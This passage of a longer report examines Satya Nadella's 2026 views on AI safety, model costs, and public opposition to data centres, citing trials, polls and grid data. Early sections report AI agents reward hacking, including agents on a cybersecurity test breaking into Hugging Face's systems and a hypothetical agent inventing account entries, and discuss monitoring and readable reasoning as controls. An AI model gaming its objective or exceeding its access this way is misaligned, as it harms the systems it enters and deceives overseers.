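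Nadella divided the recent AI safety failures into two groups. Some came from carelessness, such as badly configured containers, leaked passwords for software services and missing monitoring. The others were new, and he admitted that scientists did not yet understand them. This was more careful than the summary above the translation, which has him treating AI safety problems as ordinary bugs. His main example of the new kind was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. As he understood it, agents taking a cybersecurity test had done this by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Similarly, an agent told to improve a company's working capital might invent entries in the accounts.

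He used the phrase "insider risk" because the agent already has access to the company's systems, like a dishonest employee, and a firewall does not help. He wanted strict limits on where agents can go, live monitoring of what they do, a record that auditors can check, and outside testers who share no interest with the developer. He also wanted models to show their reasoning in language people can read, so that a customer could inspect it or compare it with another model's. In October, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), he went a little further and said an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.

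The comparison with databases is useful because it treats a dangerous flaw as a normal reason to delay a product, which engineers already accept, without any argument about whether AI will kill everyone. The hosts had asked about that, and Nadella declined to judge what people at other companies believed. But an engineer can usually reproduce a database bug, find the faulty code and test that the fault is gone. Reward hacking arises in training, and there may be no particular line of code to repair. Nadella conceded much of this when he said that people are growing these systems rather than building them. If nobody can tell when the repair is finished, "stop and fix it" could mean stopping for a very long time, which is much stricter than the "deliberate pacing" of two days before. His emphasis on monitoring suggests that he expected companies to keep using agents in the meantime.

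Later that month Nadella said of the industry, "I think we are way too self-obsessed", and added that ordinary people wanted to see the benefits of AI. *I think we are way too self-obsessed* (Endicott, 2026) presented the remark as new, but Nadella had complained to Thompson about the industry's "self-obsession" in June. Endicott's better point was that Microsoft's own AI executives kept talking about science-fiction futures while Windows users wondered why their operating system needed a chatbot.

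### Alignment does not come with scale

In October Nadella told 20VC, a podcast about venture capital, that he had been wrong to expect alignment to come with scale. Constantin (2026) mentions the admission in one sentence of *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*.

A model can understand an instruction and still find a way around it, as the reward-hacking agents did. Larger models had been better than smaller ones at understanding what people asked for, so it was reasonable to expect that they would also become better at doing what people meant. On that view, a company makes AI safer by building the next model, and a race to build it does no great harm. But if alignment doesn't come with scale, each larger model can do more damage, with no extra guarantee that it won't.

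The clearest change in Nadella's views during the year was on how to keep AI under control. In February 2025 he had already said that alignment had to work, but he thought the courts would step in before a machine ran out of control. Courts usually act after someone has been harmed. By the autumn of 2026 he was asking for tests and limits that apply before any harm occurs.

He went further at the DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November. *Satya Nadella at DealBook* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said of alignment, "If it doesn't happen, we are in a world of hurt," and called for a ban on models whose reasoning people cannot read. The ban would stop companies from building models that do their intermediate reasoning in strings of numbers instead of words, which may be more efficient. This would preserve a useful way to catch a model planning something it shouldn't, though the written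 reasoning might still not accurately describe what the model is doing.

Most of Constantin's report concerns more ordinary bugs. Outlook, Microsoft's email service, had gone down the week before because of a hidden flaw, and Nadella told CNBC the same day that the company should have done the testing beforehand. At DealBook he said he expected more outages. A fix for a critical banking system used to get a week of testing, he explained, but attackers now exploit a flaw as soon as it becomes known, so the fix goes straight into use. In September he had said that the responsible way to treat a serious fault was to stop and fix it. Two months later he was saying that AI left engineers too little time to do that properly, even with software they understood.

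### What "AGI-pilled" conceded

The Verge reported in November that Nadella now called himself "AGI-pilled", slang for someone convinced that AGI is coming and will change nearly everything. Slashdot reposted the story on the day of the DealBook interview, and its headline, *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026), makes it sound as if he had changed his mind. His own sentence began much more narrowly: "I am AGI-pilled in the sense that at an economy level". The Verge took him to mean that AI might make startling changes to the structure of the economy, which might in turn change politics.

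He conceded that the effects could be very large. In the report, he does not say that AGI exists, that it will arrive by a certain date, or that a machine will match people at most intellectual work. He also does not withdraw his 2025 objection to companies that announce their own AGI milestones. His growth benchmark and his warning to Patel about capital and labour also date from 2025. His new willingness to call himself AGI-pilled "at an economy level" in 2026 did not require him to change any of these views.

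On 6 December, Nadella wrote that "the models are already plenty capable" for much everyday office work, a concession he made without mentioning AGI. OpenAI's charter sets a higher bar for AGI. But if the models are already good enough for routine office tasks, office workers' jobs are protected mainly by slow diffusion, which Nadella wants to speed up.

### How much intelligence a task is worth

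The remark comes from Nadella (2026), *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*. The two frontiers are building intelligence and building with it, and he also calls the second the "cost-to-outcome frontier". He compares pursuing only the first to laying a railway that leads nowhere, and adds that intelligence helps to produce growth but is not evidence of it. This repeats his Davos argument for diffusion, with growth as the benchmark, but he now had a theory of how much AI a firm should buy.

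He took it from the economist George Stigler, who in 1961 asked how long a buyer should keep looking for a better price. Suppose shops sell the same washing machine for anything between $400 and $500, with each price equally likely. After *n* visits, the lowest price a buyer has found will average 400 + 100/(*n* + 1) dollars. That is $450 after one visit, about $433 after two, $425 after three and $420 after four. If each visit costs her $6 in time and petrol, she should stop after the third, because a fourth would save only $5. A landlord who needs ten machines saves ten times as much per visit and should try 12 shops. If prices ran only from $440 to $460, even a second visit would save the buyer of one machine less than the $6 it costs.

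Nadella replaces the extra visit with a stronger model or more effort from the same model. In his view, a firm should consider "how much intelligence the task is worth" and pay for more until the next increment costs more than it adds. That means spending most on tasks where results vary a lot and the stakes are high.

His best example is a system that Unilever built with Microsoft to process trade claims. The team began with a frontier model, wrote a benchmark and collected records of real claims. It then tuned open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, until they did about as well as the frontier model on the benchmark at a fraction of the cost. He points out that trade claims don't become more complicated whenever a new model comes out. He had described a similar case at Build from Land O'Lakes, the American dairy cooperative, where a model with 5 billion parameters matched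 one a hundred times larger. He also recommends "decision engines", small classifiers that choose among fixed options in milliseconds and can determine whether a task needs a large model.

These examples support him on routine work but less so on long tasks, where returns to intelligence may not diminish as Stigler's did. In a job of 20 steps where one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time. A gain of four percentage points, which might look trivial on a test of single steps, more than doubles the number of finished jobs. Stigler's buyer can also recognize a lower price, while a firm may not notice that a cheaper model's answer is wrong. Nadella partly addresses this by insisting on outcomes the firm can verify, but a good deal of office work, such as advice or a sales forecast,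 is hard to verify until it is too late.

Nadella advises firms to start with the most capable model they have, to learn what a task requires, and then to keep it for difficult cases. As AI gets cheaper, he wants them to question workflows that exist only because human time and attention were scarce. He had been drawing this lesson from the spreadsheet and the corporate forecast for years. It also limits the comparison with Stigler, because a firm cannot work out how much intelligence a task is worth if a better model might make the task unnecessary.

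On safety, the essay differs openly but briefly from what Nadella said at Davos. In January he had said it was a mistake to regard autonomous agents as outside human agency. In December he wrote of a "current lack of technical and scientific understanding" of how to scale models while keeping them aligned and safe, and said this mattered more as AI moved into cyber operations, cryptography and biology. He called the argument over pacing "the right debate to have". He also welcomed the White House's accord on superintelligence, although, as Constantin noted, Microsoft was not among the six companies that signed it in September. He then turned to costs, which he had said were his real subject.

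Nadella writes in a parenthesis that a firm using an extraordinarily capable but unaligned model for routine work may be taking on more insider risk. This adds a second reason for the preference he expressed at Davos for use over capability, since a smaller model is cheaper and can probably do less harm. But his own rule is to use frontier models for difficult, high-stakes work, and if alignment does not come with scale, those are the models a firm has most reason to worry about.

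## How far AI's benefits and public consent had come by December 2026

By December 2026 there was some good evidence on the outcomes Nadella had named at Davos. But much of it came from trials, where researchers organise the use of AI and measure the result, and so was mostly evidence of capability, in Nadella's terms.

### Trials in clinics, schools and government offices

The strongest single study is in health. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two methods of breast screening. In the standard method, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, AI software scored each scan for risk, and most scans then needed only one radiologist. Radiologists caught 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it, according to epocrates'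 summary. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Interim results had shown that AI cut reading work by 44%.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. With about 53,000 women in each group, the difference is roughly 11 cancers, which could be due to chance. The trial met its goal of showing that the AI method was no worse.

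This is good evidence that AI can improve a health service, but it supports Nadella's bargain over energy less than it seems to. The software is a specialised image reader that needs very little computing compared with a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, so a town could have better breast screening without a large data centre nearby.

The World Bank paper *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) describes one of the better trials in education, which gave secondary-school students in Nigeria six weeks of after-school English sessions with Microsoft's Copilot. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations relative to a control group, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. But the control group had no extra sessions, so the trial does not show how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from the additional lessons.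 *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a test of a plain chatbot on nearly a thousand maths students in Turkey. The chatbot raised their practice scores by 48%, but once they lost access they did 17% worse in the exam than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

In 2025 the Government Digital Service reported that 20,000 British civil servants testing Copilot had saved an average of 26 minutes a day, by their own estimate. The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at a pilot with 1,000 licences and found no good evidence that time savings had made the department more productive. Copilot users were quicker at some writing tasks but slower and less accurate at data analysis in Excel. Officials may well spend the saved time on something useful, but citizens notice only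 if a decision or a payment arrives sooner.

### Use and gain in the economy

About a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's third-quarter survey of employees, 53% said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Using AI a few times a year won't change how offices work, as Nadella wanted it to.

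Gains are harder to find. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. The survey at least asked about AI directly, but the answers rely on managers' judgment and count an effect of any size.

National statistics cannot isolate AI's effect in this way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. AI may still have had an effect. If it raised output per hour by 4% over two years in a quarter of the economy, national productivity growth would be half a percentage point a year higher, a difference that ordinary fluctuations can easily hide.

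Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, and the International Business Times reported that 2026 was on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which their share was below half. Nadella had warned of such a shift from labour to capital. But labour's share had been declining, with interruptions, for decades before ChatGPT, so AI cannot be the whole explanation.

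The figures on white-collar jobs bear most directly on Fink's unanswered question. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculated in November that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Companies had mostly stopped hiring rather than laid people off, and the report names AI as a possible cause. AI probably does not explain all of the decline, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and few firms had reorganised anything around it. Interest rates had already risen sharply by then, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. AI is a more plausible cause of the weak hiring in 2025 and 2026, but its share cannot be determined from the total.

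AI use was also uneven between countries. Brad Smith's Davos figures for the global north and south came from Microsoft's AI Diffusion Report for the second half of 2025. Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use AI from activity on its own products, adjusting for countries where people mostly use other devices. By that measure, the north's lead grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points during 2025. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025, based on use of its own model, Claude, also found much heavier use per person in rich countries. India's share of Claude use was about a quarter of what its working-age population would predict.

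### Public opinion and the refusals

On the day Nadella spoke to Fink, Pew Research Center (2026) began surveying 8,512 American adults about data centres. In *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas*, 38% say data centres are mostly bad for home energy costs and 6% say mostly good, with a similar result for the environment. Opinion was more favourable on local jobs, with 25% saying mostly good and 15% mostly bad. Many people were unsure or had not heard of data centres.

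In March, Gallup asked Americans about building AI data centres in their area, with the same wording it had long used for nuclear power stations. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of adults were opposed, including 48% of all adults who were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, and that figure had never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

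The Annenberg Public Policy Center found lower opposition that spring, at 49%, so the level depends a good deal on the question's wording. The change over time is more informative. Opposition had risen to 61% in the center's survey of 16 June to 19 July.

Governments responded quickly. *New York freezes new data centres for a year* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July the state paused approvals for up to a year for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more, the first statewide freeze in the country. Towns and counties moved even faster. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) counts more than 300 local moratoriums, with 173 passed in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025. In the third quarter, community opposition ended 16 projects, up from seven a year earlier, at an estimated cost of $64 billion in planned investment. *Data center cancellations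 double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments stopped 11 of them through denials and zoning bans and developers withdrew the other five.

Texas shows how much a pause on new data centres can depend on an election. Governor Greg Abbott had signed a tax break for data centres in 2015, but in August 2026 he halted grid approvals for large new ones, and in September he told the state's environmental agency not to issue them permits. The agency's automated filing system kept approving some permits anyway. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, predicted that he would lift the pause after the vote. Abbott lost on 3 November, and the agency was issuing permits again by the 16th, according to Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*. The grid operator was not due to publish the findings of the audit behind the pause until December.

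On the day of that election, voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Mesa reports that 40 went against development. It also reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, so some of the 56% may have been thinking about jobs or chatbots.

Nadella's warning that the industry could "quickly lose" permission looks accurate when measured by votes but premature when measured by delayed data center capacity. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that only about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in areas with a local moratorium were likely to face a delay, excluding the Texas permit freeze. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* explains that most moratoriums did not affect a project's site,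 permit or timeline. For example, a county that stops taking applications does not stop a project it has already approved. SemiAnalysis still expected 38 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027, though Davis and Olson give its estimate as more than 50.

Moratoriums also leave existing data centres running. The landowners on Bougainville closed a working mine, whereas American towns have mostly refused proposed data centres, which developers can often build in another county.

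### Whether data centres raise household bills

Electricity prices in Virginia, Illinois and Ohio, which all have many data centres, rose 12% to 16% faster than the national average, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft pledges to cover data center power costs as community pushback grows*. That is only a correlation, and fuel prices, storms and the replacement of old power lines also raise bills.

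More direct evidence comes from PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 states, including those three. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available when demand peaks, and households bear much of the cost. Its independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculated that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for 2025–26, or 63% of the total.

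By contrast, Wiser and colleagues (2025), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle, found that across the country, states where electricity demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. New customers can share a grid's large fixed costs.

The two results are consistent. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, at an average of 10 cents each. A data centre then buys another 200 million. If serving it costs the utility an extra $10 million, the average price drops to about 9.2 cents. If it costs $40 million, because the utility must build a power station and new lines, the average rises to about 11.7 cents. Price drops were common in the past because utilities had spare capacity. With so many data centres arriving at once, a rise becomes more likely, unless regulators make the data centres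 pay the difference.

### What Microsoft promised, and what it had done

A week before Davos, Microsoft had promised to pay that difference. Its *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes five commitments to American communities with Microsoft data centres, covering electricity prices, water, jobs, local taxes, and AI training and charities. It calls asking the public to help pay for AI's electricity unfair and "politically unrealistic" when technology companies are so profitable.

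Microsoft says it will ask utilities and state commissions to set its electricity rates high enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centres, including new infrastructure. This is a serious offer, but regulators have to accept it, and it may not cover every cost. In an auction like PJM's, extra demand raises the price for all buyers, so Microsoft's neighbours would pay more even if Microsoft paid its own bill in full.

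Microsoft pledged to reduce the water it withdraws per megawatt by 40% by 2030. The Decoder reported this as a 40% cut in water consumption, but total withdrawals can rise even if Microsoft meets the target, provided its capacity grows by more than two-thirds. Priest and Solomon report in *Inside Microsoft’s two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth* that water intensity had improved by 25% by 2025, from a 2022 baseline, and that Microsoft returned more water than it withdrew worldwide in its 2025 financial year. The January pledge was stricter because it promised to return water to the districts it came from, and water restored in one region does not replenish a distant region's supply.

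Microsoft's newest data centers recirculate their coolant and evaporate no water. In June, Nadella compared their water needs to those of a single restaurant (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says its AI data centers consume less water*). Older sites with cooling towers can each use around a billion litres a year, though they make up a small share of Microsoft's data centers.

Microsoft says it won't ask towns to reduce their property tax rates. It makes no such promise about state taxes, such as the sales tax from which Texas exempts data centres for 20 years. Its showcase is Quincy, a farming town in Washington state where it has built more than 20 data centres since 2008. Property tax revenue in the county has tripled, and Quincy has a new medical centre and a renovated high school. Microsoft also credits its data centres with halving the town's poverty rate between 2013 and 2023, but that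 is harder to accept without a comparison with similar towns. Quincy also has hydropower from the Columbia River, as OPB's *A small town in Central Washington is Microsoft’s answer* (2026) points out, and few other places can copy that.

By late 2026 the largest visible step on electricity was in Pecos, West Texas. Orrick's *Microsoft Expands Global Data Center Capacity with 2 GW Data Center* (2026) announced that Microsoft had signed a 20-year contract in July with a Chevron subsidiary for a power station to supply a new two-gigawatt campus directly. Sina's *微软(MSFT.US)承诺自行承担数据中心电力成本 今年拟斥资1170亿美元扩建AI基础设施* (2026) reported that Noelle Walsh, who runs Microsoft's data-centre operations, told a Houston conference in November that the company did not want other customers to pay for its growth. Sina also reported that Abbott's pause had held up the project, which Chevron hoped to start running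 in 2028.

Nadella had told Fink that this arrangement, power "behind the meter", would not scale in the long run. It should spare households most of the cost of new lines and power stations, which reduces the objection about bills. But the plant will burn natural gas, which adds to the objection about pollution.

### Why people object

Nadella's argument implies that people object to data centres because AI has not done enough for them. In April, Gallup asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution or noise. About a fifth mentioned traffic, land or the quality of local life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher bills. Most of the remaining reasons were worries about AI itself. Two-thirds of supporters gave economic reasons, mainly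 jobs, and far fewer mentioned any benefit from AI.

Annenberg's surveys support this. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, while the share of people who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. General disappointment with AI would probably have changed both figures.

Polls differ on which concern about data centres matters most. *NEW POLLING*, from the environmental advocacy group Climate Power, asked people to choose the more worrying of two issues, and utility costs won 64% of the pairings. In Gallup's data, 73% of people worried about energy prices and supply opposed a local data centre, compared with 65% of those who weren't. The gap was much larger for worry about the environment, at 78% against 52%. People may put bills first when a pollster offers them as an option, but water first when they have to think of a reason themselves.

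None of this quite refutes Nadella's argument. People asked about a building near their homes will naturally mention water and noise, even if they would put up with both for something they valued, as they put up with sirens and traffic from hospitals. E&E News described a Politico poll in which many Americans said they would support a local data centre even if it raised their electricity bills a little, so some opponents would consider better terms.

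AI can produce a large total benefit and still leave people near a data centre worse off. Suppose a data centre saves ten million users $20 a year each, and costs 5,000 nearby households $300 a year each in bills, noise and lost property value. The total gain is $200 million and the total loss is $1.5 million, an enormous surplus by Nadella's measure. Yet a nearby household that uses the service is still $280 worse off, and it has a vote on the zoning. If diffusion doubled the benefit to every user, the household would still lose $260, and the extra use might require a second data centre. Paying each household its $300 would take less than 1% of the gain. Thompson's dividend, which Nadella said in June he was open to, would do more to win consent in that town than further diffusion.

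Compensating neighbours also has limits. Fortune (2026) reported a survey in which only 8% of the people who opposed data centres lived near one. This is partly because few Americans live near a data centre, but it means that most opponents would never receive a local dividend. Some of them still have a direct interest, because a PJM auction can raise electricity bills several states away.

Others may not trust the companies. Relae, the research firm behind the cancellation figures, named a lack of transparency as one of the main themes in local disputes. *Microsoft, Your Data Center Buildout Ran Into a Problem*, by the campaign group Stand.earth, credits Microsoft with promising to end the non-disclosure agreements that kept its plans secret from residents, but says communities are still shut out of decisions. Residents who learn about a project after their officials have agreed to it have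 little reason to believe a promise about their water, however good the data center's technology is.
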